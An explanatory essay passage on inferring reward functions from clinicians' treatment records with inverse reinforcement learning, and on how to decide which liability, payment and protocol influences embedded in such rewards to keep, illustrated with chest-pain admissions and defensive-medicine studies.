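# Which Institutional Influences to Keep in a Reward Learned from Clinicians: Four Tests and Where They Disagree

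## What a reward learned from clinicians contains

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate a decision-maker's goals from a record of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a numerical objective, called a reward, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the reversed problem in 2000, and it suits tasks, common in medicine, for which nobody can write down a good objective. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, give the example of an intensive-care doctor who explains that a drug is meant to raise the patient's blood pressure. The doctor also keeps the dose low because too much of the drug is dangerous, and treatment records may show both aims even though the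 explanation mentions only the first.

The method produces an *inferred reward*, a numerical objective that researchers estimate from experts' observed choices and then train an AI system to pursue. Malpractice law, payment rules and hospital protocols affect what clinicians order, as do medical considerations, so a reward estimated from their orders will contain traces of these institutional influences. Only some of these traces protect patients, so the people who build the system have to decide which ones to keep.

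### How choices become a reward

Researchers first describe care as a chain of steps. At each step the patient is in a *state*, s, a set of measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate. The clinician takes an *action*, a, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both s and a. A *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. For example, *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) described 17,898 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 46 features in four-hour blocks. The action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

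A treatment given now changes what is possible later, so a sensible clinician considers more than the immediate reward. The relevant quantity is the long-run value Q(s, a), which is the reward for the current action plus the expected later rewards, with more distant rewards counting for somewhat less.

The last ingredient is an assumption about the experts. They need not be perfect. They only have to choose better actions more often than worse ones, and more reliably so when the difference is large. For two options, a and b, the standard formula is the logistic one:

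P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / [exp(Q(s, a)/σ) + exp(Q(s, b)/σ)]

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the clinician picks a when the patient is in state s, exp is the exponential function, Q(s, a) and Q(s, b) are the long-run values of the two options, and σ (sigma) is a positive number that sets how loosely choices follow values. Only the gap between the two values matters. If the values are equal, the clinician picks each option half the time. If a is better by σ, the clinician picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3σ, 95% of the time. For any given gap, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1 as σ shrinks towards zero and one half as σ grows.

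Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace two interpretations of the randomness in this formula to two disciplines. Economists assume that the decision-maker always picks the best option but sees things the observer does not. Some machine-learning versions treat the randomness as error. If a doctor orders a surprising scan, the error interpretation treats the order as a mistake. The economists' interpretation assumes the doctor had a reason that the database does not record, such as something noticed at the bedside or a lawsuit the previous spring.

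To estimate the reward, the researcher usually writes it as a weighted sum of features, computes how probable the recorded choices would be under trial weights, and adjusts the weights until the records are as probable as possible. Rawat and Rust show that in the most common version of this method, the best-fitting model accumulates each feature at the same average rate as the experts did. A feature's weight therefore depends on how much of it the clinicians' choices produced, whatever caused those choices.

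Most of the clinical applications are in intensive care. Lee and colleagues inferred a reward for vasopressor dosing in sepsis, and the resulting policy matched the clinicians' dose level about 79% of the time. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, added intravenous fluids. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when to take patients off a ventilator and how much to sedate them. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez studied low blood pressure.

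### Why the choices do not reveal the reason

Suppose that hospital records show clinicians ordering a head scan for 73% of patients with a minor head injury and no warning signs. With σ set to 1, the formula puts the value of scanning one unit above the value of not scanning. That unit could consist of quite different things:

| | Benefit to the patient | Protection from a lawsuit | Income from the scan | Total gap | Predicted share scanned |
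|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Reward B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Reward C | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |

All three rewards fit the records equally well, although under reward C the scan does the patient more harm than good. Ten million more records would let us estimate the 73% more precisely but would not help us determine the split.

The split matters when circumstances change. If a new law removed all liability for unscanned minor head injuries, clinicians who act on reward B would reduce their scanning to 55% of these patients. A computer trained to maximise reward A would scan all of them both before and after the law, because a maximiser always takes the option with the higher value, even when clinicians only tend to take it.

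The problem is general. Rawat and Rust show that choice probabilities reveal differences between long-run values and nothing more, and that many rewards produce the same differences. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h there, and β is the discount factor, the number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The new reward pays a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on departure, so the best course of action stays the same. Once treatments start to affect patients differently, the two rewards can recommend different things. Rawat and Rust also point out a degenerate case: a reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probability fits the behaviour perfectly. It amounts to an instruction to do whatever clinicians do.

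Yu and colleagues ran into the difficulty in real records when they scored ventilator care with seven weighted terms. Equal weights reproduced the clinicians' combined decisions on ventilation and sedation 53.5% of the time, and the inferred weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, reproduced them 53.9% of the time. Three randomly drawn weightings reproduced between 14% and 24% of the decisions, so the data ruled out some rewards but barely distinguished the inferred weights from equal ones. The largest inferred weight fell on the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, and it may reflect two concerns. Long ventilation is bad for patients, and it is also expensive for the hospital. Yu and colleagues mention the expense.

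A learned reward is harder to interpret when the data omit information the clinicians used. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the database omits blood pressure, an analyst may conclude either that B is the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, or that every decision was right and a variable is missing. The choice depends on whether the analyst trusts the data or the doctors. Benac and colleagues can estimate how much information must be missing for the doctors' decisions to be near-optimal, but they cannot identify that information.

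The missing variable can easily be institutional. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez built their interpretable reward from five features: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. None of these measures legal exposure or the price of a procedure. If either influenced treatment, its effect went into the weights of the clinical features that correlated with it, or into the scatter that σ absorbs.

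Cleaning the data helps only partly. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) estimated a reward, discarded the half of the treatment courses that departed furthest from it, and estimated again. This can remove one doctor's lapses, but not a fear of lawsuits that all the doctors share, because the procedure judges each course against a consensus that includes that fear. All the intensive-care studies named so far also draw on the records of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so an analyst cannot compare clinicians who were bound by a hospital-wide rule with clinicians who were not. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that one can recover a reward, up to a constant, by observing the same agent in two environments that respond to its actions in sufficiently different ways. For liability or payment, the natural counterpart is to compare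 clinicians who work under different rules.

### Where a component came from, and whether it should stay

An *institutional component* is a part of the inferred reward that exists because of liability, payment or organisational rules, whether or not it also serves patients. The safe ranges in the ventilator study's reward, such as a heart rate of at most 130, are a visible example. Yu and colleagues took them from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania's guidelines for removing a breathing tube and applied them to the Boston records. They also report that their first algorithm never settled on an answer, and they blamed features such as length of stay, which depended partly on how short of space the intensive-care wards were.

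*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists institutional protocols among the reasons why clinicians often fall short of the near-optimal behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Some protocols surely do have this effect, but one that gets a tired doctor to give antibiotics promptly brings the doctor's behaviour closer to optimal.

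Interviews with clinicians, and comparisons between those who work under different rules, can help explain where a component of the reward came from. Knowing its causes does not settle the evaluative question of whether it should be part of what the machine pursues, as a few invented but ordinary cases show.

Fear of liability can make a doctor's care better or worse. A doctor who worries about negligence claims phones a patient about a suspicious biopsy the same evening instead of sending a letter that would take a week, so the patient gets treatment sooner. Another doctor with the same worry scans a child just to have a picture on file, although an examination has already shown that a bleed is very unlikely, and the child receives radiation from the scan. Both are practicing *defensive medicine*, meaning care that a clinician gives or avoids at least partly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit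 or of blame. Of these two habits, only the prompt phone call looks worth copying into a machine.

Payment also has both kinds of influence. Under *fee-for-service*, a practice earns money for each service it delivers. A fee per vaccination gives the practice a reason to contact families who missed a dose, but a fee per endoscopy gives it a reason to call patients back after one year when their last result would justify waiting five.

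A habit's origin can still be some evidence that it helps patients, as when clinicians formed it by watching what worked. A habit that grew out of a price list would exist even if patients gained nothing, so it needs some other justification. A medical origin doesn't guarantee that a habit helps, since doctors bled their patients for centuries in good faith.

### Four tests and their possible verdicts

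The evaluative question needs a standard, and there is real disagreement about whose judgement should supply it. Four candidates are:

- The clinician test: keep a component if clinicians endorse it after informed reflection on why they act that way.
- The patient test: keep a component if patients who understand its effects and its source endorse it.
- The publicity test: keep a component if the institution can state its reason openly, and those affected accept the reason as relevant and can appeal against it.
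- The veil test: keep a component if people would choose it without knowing which affected position they will occupy.

Any test must produce an instruction that an engineer can carry out. "Keep" leaves the component at its estimated weight, and "remove" sets that weight to zero. The engineer can also reduce the component, by lowering its weight or capping its influence, or keep it but disclose it, by having the system tell the clinician or the patient that a recommendation rests partly on, say, legal risk.

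The choice of instruction can change what the system does, but it does not always. Under reward C in the scan example, removing the income term lowers the gap in favour of scanning from 1.0 to 0.2, so a system that maximises the reward still scans. Removing the lawsuit term as well lowers the gap to −0.5, and the system stops scanning. An engineer with only a general dislike of defensive medicine could not work this out. A test can give a usable verdict only on a component that someone has already named, with an estimate of its size and a description of the patients it affects.

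## Stating the component to be tested

An analyst turns a component's weight into a claim that people can judge. A usable claim states what clinicians do, which institutional condition makes them do it more or less, how large the effect is, who gains, who loses, and what reason clinicians or managers give.

### A running example

Emergency doctors often have to decide whether to admit or discharge a patient with chest pain whose heart is probably healthy. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (Quinn, Chung and Kim, 2023) reports that chest pain accounts for about 5% of emergency visits in the United States, and that doctors miss up to 2% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. Missed cases lead to an average malpractice payout of $2.3 million, the highest for any emergency complaint. Admission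 also has risks, such as hospital infections and false alarms that lead to unnecessary procedures. Researchers have also tried a decision aid with patients facing this choice, and that work will help with the patient test.

Suppose an analyst has estimated a reward from one hospital's records and split the difference in reward between admitting and discharging a low-risk patient into three terms. The numbers below are invented, and positive numbers favour admission.

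- Patient outcomes: −0.6
- Liability: +0.4
- Fees: +0.3

The terms add up to +0.1. If we treat the decision as a single step and set σ to 1, the logistic formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or 0.52, so the hospital admits 52% of these patients. American hospitals admit far fewer, only 16.6% in the insurance records that Quinn and colleagues studied. The invented hospital is close to an even split so that each term matters, and removing either institutional term would make discharge more likely than admission.

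The analyst can now write out the two institutional components:

| | Liability component | Fee component |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Admitting a patient with low-risk chest pain | Admitting a patient with low-risk chest pain |
| Institutional condition | Patients can sue over a missed heart attack | The hospital earns more from an admission than from a discharge |
| Size | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Who gains | The doctor and the hospital, through fewer claims; the few patients whose heart trouble shows up overnight | The hospital; the same few patients |
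| Who bears the cost | Patients who did not need the stay; whoever pays the bill | Patients who did not need the stay; whoever pays the bill |
| Reason offered | "We can't afford to miss a heart attack" | "Admissions keep the ward open" |

The outcome term, −0.6, is an average. Most low-risk patients lose a little from a night in hospital, but a very small number gain enormously. The table includes those few because a judge who sees only the average will not know that anyone gains.

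The reason offered has its own row because it may not match the condition. A doctor can sincerely say they are worried about missing a heart attack, yet admit more patients in years when lawsuits are common. The analyst should record the reason as people give it, then use the tests to judge whether it is good enough.

### Estimating the size from similar patients

As with the head scans, the split cannot be worked out from the hospital's own records. Most researchers have surveyed doctors instead. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, a review written around two malpractice-related cases, reports that 57% of studies on the subject relied on physician surveys and only 9% on primary statistical analysis. In the five states with the highest malpractice risk, 68% of physicians said they practised defensively, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest. Answers that vary so little with legal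 risk are a poor measure of its effect.

Changes in the law look more promising, but they can also mislead. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* (2023) warns that poor care may itself lead to more claims, higher insurance premiums and new laws. A reform and the change in care that follows it may then both result from the same problem. The analyst needs similar patients who fall under different rules for some reason unrelated to their health.

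The US military provides such a comparison. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but family members treated there can. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital under the programme can also sue, including active-duty patients. The National Bureau of Economic Research's plain-language account, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports nearly 12 million beneficiaries between 2003 and 2013 in a programme that costs $50 billion a year.

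Simply comparing active-duty patients on and off base would mix legal immunity with everything else that differs between military and civilian hospitals. So Frakes and Gruber subtracted the same difference for patients who can sue in both places:

effect of immunity = (active-duty on base − active-duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)

The subtraction works if the other differences between the hospitals affect both groups of patients equally. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found such differences in childbirth care, which used slightly more resources off base and had notably better outcomes there.

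Another problem is that patients partly choose where to go, and sicker ones may choose differently. Frakes and Gruber addressed this by using base hospital closures (their online appendix lists fifteen), which moved patients for reasons unrelated to their illnesses. For people who had lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure reduced the chance of receiving inpatient care at any military hospital by 23%. As patients moved to civilian hospitals, active-duty patients had just gained the right to sue, and their treatment became more intensive relative to that of other patients.

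Both approaches led to about the same figure. Inpatient spending was 5% lower when patients could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm across several outcomes, including deaths and readmissions, but this does not show that no harm occurred. Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days of admission, and death and readmission rates would miss a late diagnosis that left someone in pain for a month.

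Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and an analyst who uses the 5% figure should describe it the same way. NBER's account mentions two reasons the result may not apply elsewhere. Military doctors are more likely to draw a salary, so they may respond to legal risk differently from doctors who also earn a fee for each test, and active-duty patients are healthier than most. The 5% is also an average over all kinds of inpatient care, so it cannot be used as the weight for any one decision.

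Quinn and colleagues provide a closer measurement for chest pain. They examined about 1.16 million low-risk visits between 2008 and 2017 and compared each state with itself over time, which removed lasting differences between states. One additional paid malpractice claim per 100,000 people was associated with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in admissions (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.3). An increase of one claim per 100,000 is large, since the average was 2.5. They found no association for heart attacks, where doctors have little discretion, so it is less likely that hospitals in those states and years were simply admitting more patients of every kind. An earlier study by the same group, *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (2020), found a similar pattern for low-risk patients who had fainted.

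The analyst can convert such an effect to the scale of the reward by inverting the logistic formula. A share p corresponds to a gap of σ·ln[p/(1 − p)], where ln is the natural logarithm. A rise from 16.6% to 20.3% moves the gap from −1.61 to −1.37, so with σ at 1, an additional claim per 100,000 people shifts the gap by about 0.24 in favour of admission. This assumes that the claims caused the rise in admissions, which a comparison of states over time cannot establish. The invented +0.4 also measures a larger change, the whole difference between a hospital that patients can sue and one they cannot.

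Quinn and colleagues' data offer little evidence about who benefits from the additional admissions because, to isolate low-risk cases, the study excluded anyone who died within 30 days or stayed in hospital for three days or more. A patient whose admission saved them from an unsuspected heart problem is probably missing from the data. The researchers also had no heart tracings or blood-test results. Their cost figures are more useful for the statement. Costs averaged $20,216 for patients who were admitted and $3,096 for those who went home, although the admitted patients were also older.

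### Whether doctors really gain protection

The table lists fewer claims as a gain for the doctor, which also needs evidence. In *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims*, Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015) linked more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida to the malpractice records of 24,637 physicians. They adjusted each physician's average hospital charges for the patients' age, sex, race, diagnosis and other illnesses, and counted the claims that arose from incidents in the following year. Among internists, the chance of a claim was 1.5% for the lowest-spending fifth and 0.3% for the highest. Among obstetricians, it was 5.7% for those with the lowest caesarean rates and 2.7% for those with the highest. The pattern also held when they compared the same physician in different years, so a fixed trait such as a pleasant manner cannot explain all of it.

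Katz takes the internists' figures as evidence that extra tests and admissions protect doctors. Bishop and Pesko (2015), in *Does defensive medicine protect doctors against malpractice claims?*, thought it was too early to conclude this. Their caution seems right, since Jena and colleagues had no measure of how ill the patients were and could not tell whether the higher spenders were acting defensively.

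Even if spending does reduce claims, the reason might be that more care prevents injuries, which benefits both patients and doctors. Or the extra care might only give doctors more documentation for their legal defence, which does nothing for patients. The Florida data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the entry under "who gains" should be that doctors probably do and that the benefit to patients is unknown.

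### What overrides can add

Fees are harder to isolate than lawsuits because a doctor's income may depend on a contract that covers the whole practice, and the doctor may not know how a particular patient's insurer pays. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that a clinician who sees two similar heart-failure patients in a row will almost certainly treat them alike, even if different contracts cover them. In their account, payment works slowly, by influencing which protocols and support staff an organisation builds up and which skills its clinicians get to practise. If this is right, comparing one doctor's patients by insurer would make the fee component look like zero. The analyst would have to compare organisations with similar patients but different contracts.

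Singh and colleagues propose to learn from *overrides*, the occasions when a clinician changes or rejects an AI system's recommendation. An override is informative because the clinician has seen one option and chosen another. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ over r | s, c, κ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ)·[R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]))

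Here s is the patient's state, as before, c is the contract and organisational context, κ (kappa) is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is the reward. The factor β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ plays the same role as 1/σ in the earlier formula. Both β₀ and β₁ are positive, so the choices of more capable clinicians follow the reward more closely and count for more when the system learns.

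Their reason for including capability is a case in which 35 of 50 primary care doctors override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they doubt their own skill with it. A system that counted these as 35 votes against the drug would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. To avoid it, they sort overrides into five types and attach a different correction to each:

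| Type of override | What has happened | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not | The description of the patient's state |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing; the case leaves the preference data |
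| Protocol | A local rule or standing order takes precedence | The description of the contract and organisation |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | The estimate of the clinician's capability, perhaps with an offer of support |

Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, what their colleagues did, and any brief reason they selected.

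The sorting would help someone writing a component statement. If a clinic requires a cardiologist's signature before anyone starts the drug, the resulting overrides go into the description of the organisation, where an analyst can find the rule and name it. In an ordinary inferred reward, those overrides would look like a medical opinion about the drug.

Fear of lawsuits, however, has no row in the table. Singh and colleagues' example of a capability override is a nurse practitioner who refers a patient elsewhere to avoid risk. An experienced doctor who does the same thing because of an old lawsuit would probably count as exercising judgement, and the fear would enter the reward with a high weight. They recognise the general danger, which they call *amplification bias*. If the most capable clinicians share a bias, giving them more weight strengthens it.

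The contract is also an input to the reward, as the c in R(s, a, c). Singh and colleagues intend this because they hold that the right action under a contract depends on both clinical value and economic context. This assumes that economic context should affect the right action, which is part of what anyone choosing which institutional influences to keep has to decide. Singh and colleagues rely on contracts that pay when a patient reaches a health target, such as controlled blood pressure, to align economic context with clinical value. Such contracts may well do better than fee-for-service, but the payment is still an institutional component and needs its own statement.

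All the authors work for Altitude, and the framework grew out of a single deployment under outcome-based contracts, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that these contracts produce the best training data. The framework's predictions were still being validated when they published in April 2026. They also concede that contract and capability are partly linked, because organisations with different contracts train their clinicians differently. The five types are a sensible checklist for now, but nobody has yet shown that a system can reliably sort real overrides into them.

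### How bad wording spoils the tests

Suppose the analyst had written "fear of liability makes doctors do more". This is too broad to be true. Quinn and colleagues found no association between claims and admissions for heart attacks, and Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found suggestive evidence that legal immunity *increases* caesareans in military hospitals, so liability seems to reduce them there. The sentence also covers both the prompt phone call about a biopsy and the pointless scan of a child. Clinicians and patients asked to judge it will think of whichever case comes to mind, so two people may disagree about the sentence while agreeing about both cases. And because the sentence does not identify who is affected, no one behind a veil of ignorance can consider the worst-off position.

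Wording that relies on motive causes a different problem. Katz describes a physician who had lost a patient to an abscess near the spine and settled the lawsuit for $400,000. Six years after the first case, the physician ordered a scan for another patient with back pain, almost entirely out of fear of litigation, and it revealed an abscess that surgeons could treat. A rule against scans that doctors order for their own protection would have excluded that one. The case shows why the statement needs to include the effect on patients as well as the doctor's state of mind, although one lucky scan doesn't justify scanning everybody.

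Motives are usually mixed. Katz cites an estimate that 2.9% of inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1% are partly defensive. A component limited to purely defensive care would leave out more than three quarters of this spending.

The most damaging mistake is to fuse liability with caution. In the chest-pain example, an analyst without data on lawsuits might fit a single term called "concern for patient outcomes", with a weight of −0.6 + 0.4, or −0.2. Clinicians and patients would endorse such a term, the hospital could publicize it, and nobody choosing without knowledge of their own position would object. The term would pass all four tests, and the system would treat an unnecessary admission as only a third as bad as it is. If the analyst had called the same term "defensive caution", people might well vote to remove it. The engineer would then delete the patient's interest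 along with liability, leaving only the fee in the reward.

To separate liability from caution, the analyst can ask what clinicians would do if patients could no longer sue but were just as ill. Any change in what clinicians do is due to liability, and the rest is caution. If no comparison between institutions can answer this question, the analyst should state a range. For example, the records might be compatible with a liability term from +0.2 to +0.6 and a corresponding outcome term from −0.4 to −0.8, which always sum to −0.2. The people who judge the component should see both ends of the range. If they would keep the component at one end and remove it at the other, the analyst needs better data before anyone changes the reward.

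## Asking clinicians what they endorse on reflection

In the clinician test, an organiser shows a component statement, such as the one about low-risk chest pain, to the clinicians whose choices produced the reward. The organiser has to find out what they think of the influence once they know how it works and have had time to consider it. Their past choices are not enough to show endorsement, because the reward was inferred from those choices and every component would pass if acting on an influence counted as endorsing it.

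### What endorsement means

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls set out the conditions for a trustworthy moral judgement, which he called a *considered judgement*. The judge must have nothing to fear or personally gain from the decision. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind, and the judge must first look into the facts and hear everyone concerned. The judge must also feel sure of the answer, and other competent judges must reach the same answer in similar cases. An emergency doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain has good reason to fear the consequences, so an ordinary admission decision doesn't qualify.

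In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls said that when a considered judgement conflicts with a principle people find attractive, they should revise one or the other until the two fit, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. He thought people were especially likely to give up a judgement if they found an explanation for it that undermined their confidence in it. The finding that admissions rise with malpractice claims could be such an explanation for a doctor who believes that chest-pain admissions are purely a medical matter. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

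In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on it. An addict who hates the addiction acts on the craving but wishes they had acted on the desire to abstain.

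The same distinction applies to the fear of lawsuits. Two doctors may admit a patient partly because a missed heart attack could lead to a lawsuit. One is ashamed of this and wishes only the patient's risk had influenced the decision. The other thinks the fear makes her more careful at the end of a long shift and would not want to lose it. Their records are identical, but only the second doctor endorses the liability component.

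Ideal-adviser theories set a much higher standard of information. They hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want. Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Facts and Values* (1986). Older theories used an impartial outsider instead, such as Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a standpoint for assessing moral rules.

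Connie Rosati developed a standard objection in 1995. Full information about a life includes knowing what it is like to live it, and that kind of experience changes people. A doctor who has been through a malpractice trial knows something that other doctors do not, but may also care about different things afterwards. It is then unclear why a doctor who has never faced a claim should defer to an adviser with such a different outlook. The clinician test can avoid most of this problem by having the organiser supply only the facts about one component, without trying to work out what an all-knowing doctor would want.

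Even this modest kind of endorsement can differ from habit. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 trainee doctors about gifts from drug companies. Thirteen thought it inappropriate to accept free conference lunches, and 18 thought the same about pens, but all of them had accepted the gifts they disapproved of. A habit can also go unnoticed. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* describes defensive practice so ingrained that it has become "unconscious".

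A satisfaction survey would not help, because people can be happy with an arrangement and still not want it to affect their decisions. A doctor may enjoy the income from admissions, for example, but not want it to influence who gets admitted. Doctors may also vote to keep a safety checklist that they hate filling in.

### Running the test

No published study seems to have run the whole test on a learned reward, so anyone running it has to combine Rawls's conditions with lessons from related research.

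The first decision is whom to ask. Rawls wanted judges who have ordinary intelligence, know the case, are willing to reconsider their opinions, and can imagine other people's interests as their own. He warned against defining competence by membership of a group, which he saw as a mark of ideology. The better reason to put clinicians on the panel is therefore that they know what an admission involves, since a medical licence alone is not sufficient. For chest pain, the panel would include the emergency doctors who decide whether to admit patients and the ward doctors and nurses who look after them overnight. It should also include some clinicians who work under different payment or liability rules.

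The organiser then discloses the size of the component, preferably as a number of patients, because few doctors can judge a weight of +0.4. In the chest-pain example, the hospital admitted 52% of low-risk patients, and its records were compatible with a liability term between +0.2 and +0.6. Removing that term from the logistic formula lowers the admission rate to about 48% if the term is +0.2 and 38% if it is +0.6. So roughly 5 to 15 of every 100 low-risk patients stay overnight because patients can sue. Each clinician should also see how often they admit such patients, how much of their income depends on admissions, and how often doctors in their specialty face a claim.

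Clinicians are worth asking to guess their own figures before they see them. Larkin, Sanseverino and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of emergency physicians' self-estimates of CT scan utilization*, gave 25 emergency physicians an anonymous graph of how often they and their colleagues ordered CT scans, and asked each to pick out their own bar. Five chose the right tenth of the distribution, 16 guessed too high and four guessed too low. The four who guessed too low ordered the most scans, 53 per 100 patients, compared with 31 for those who guessed too high.

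The true figures did not reduce scanning, which rose about as much in this group as in a control group. That would not be a failure in the clinician test, which aims for an informed opinion. But a doctor who learns that colleagues scan more may feel reassured without good reason, because a rank among colleagues doesn't show how many scans patients need.

The questions should cover both individual cases and a general rule. The cases can come from closed files with the names removed, so that the conflict of interests was real but the clinician judging it faces no consequences. For each file, the clinician says whether legal risk should have counted towards admitting the patient. For the general rule, the clinician says whether software that advises on every low-risk patient should give weight to the hospital's legal risk.

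A clinician can reasonably endorse an influence on doctors' decisions but not on those of a system that maximises the learned reward. The same influence that leads doctors to admit a few more patients would lead the system to admit all of them. Someone who approves of a colleague's caution on one difficult night may not want it applied to a thousand patients. If a clinician's answers about the two cases conflict, the organiser should point this out and let them change either one, as Rawls's account of reflective equilibrium suggests.

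The organiser should ask clinicians before the disclosure, straight after it, and again some weeks later. Comparing the first two answers shows whether the information changed their opinion, and the third shows whether the change lasted. Laura Weidinger and colleagues used a related measure in their experiment on the veil of ignorance. If malpractice law or the hospital's contracts change, the organiser should run a new round, because the facts that clinicians were judging have changed. Asking physicians what they would want as patients belongs with the patient test.

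### What doctors mean by "defensive"

The closest existing evidence comes from doctors who rated their own orders. For *The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services*, Rothberg, Class and colleagues (2014) recruited 36 hospital doctors in Massachusetts, although AJMC's *13% of Hospital Costs Motivated by Malpractice Fear* (2014) gives the number as 39. The doctors rated each of the previous day's orders from 0 (not at all defensive) to 4 (completely defensive).

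Clinicians rated 4,215 orders for 769 patients and considered 28% of them at least partly defensive. According to Medical Xpress' *Measuring defensive medicine costs on three hospital services* (2014), defensive care accounted for $226 of the average $1,695 spent per patient, or 13%. The study appears to be the source of Katz's figure of 2.9% for purely defensive costs.

The graded scale probably affected the result. In 2008, internists in the same state had reported that liability concerns motivated 27% of their CT scans and 14% of their hospital admissions. Rothberg and colleagues found that doctors rated only 2% of radiology and 2% of hospital days as completely defensive. An organiser who accepts only yes or no answers will group doctors who thought mainly about the patient with those who thought mainly about liability.

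The ratings were also only weakly related to spending. AJMC reports that doctors who rated at least 10% of their orders as defensive spent $1,679 per patient, compared with $1,700 for the others. None of the attitudes the researchers measured predicted costs. A panel of doctors chosen for their strong views on lawsuits would therefore not necessarily include those whose care costs the most.

Researchers obtained similar results in primary care at four Cleveland Clinic practices in 2013. Twenty-one physicians, all on fixed salaries, rated 1,234 orders for 347 patients. They rated 90% of the orders as not at all defensive and fewer than 1% as mostly or completely defensive. Weighting each order's cost in proportion to its rating, the researchers estimated that 3.1% of the total cost was defensive. Physicians who gave high ratings and those who gave low ratings again spent about the same, roughly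 $240 per visit. One explanation the researchers offered is that some doctors mistake their own caution for the standard of care. More than half of the invited physicians declined to take part, so the 3.1% could be too high or too low.

Neither study measured endorsement. A doctor who rates an order as defensive is describing a motive and may still think the order was right. In a comment published alongside the hospital study, the physician Don McCanne argued that most care doctors label defensive is appropriate. A test that rarely finds anything can still be worth ordering if a positive result would change the treatment. Rothberg observed in MedCity News' *Study of 4,215 orders shows $226 spent per patient on unnecessary care* (2014) that some people would call an order defensive and others would call it the standard of care.

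Other surveys use wording that comes closer to having doctors disown their behaviour. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* (Ortashi, Virdee and colleagues, 2013) found that 78% of 204 doctors practised some form of defensive medicine and that 59% ordered unnecessary tests. But "unnecessary" is ambiguous, since a doctor may think a test was unnecessary for the diagnosis but sensible in the circumstances. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* (2026) reports that 84.4% of doctors at least sometimes did things they saw as "precautionary or unnecessary". A doctor who calls an act precautionary is defending it, so this figure mixes doctors who stand by their behaviour with doctors who regret it.

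### How much agreement to require

Well-informed clinicians may still disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. In one case, the parents of a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding in the brain want intensive care to continue, and the doctor must choose between continued ventilation and comfort care.

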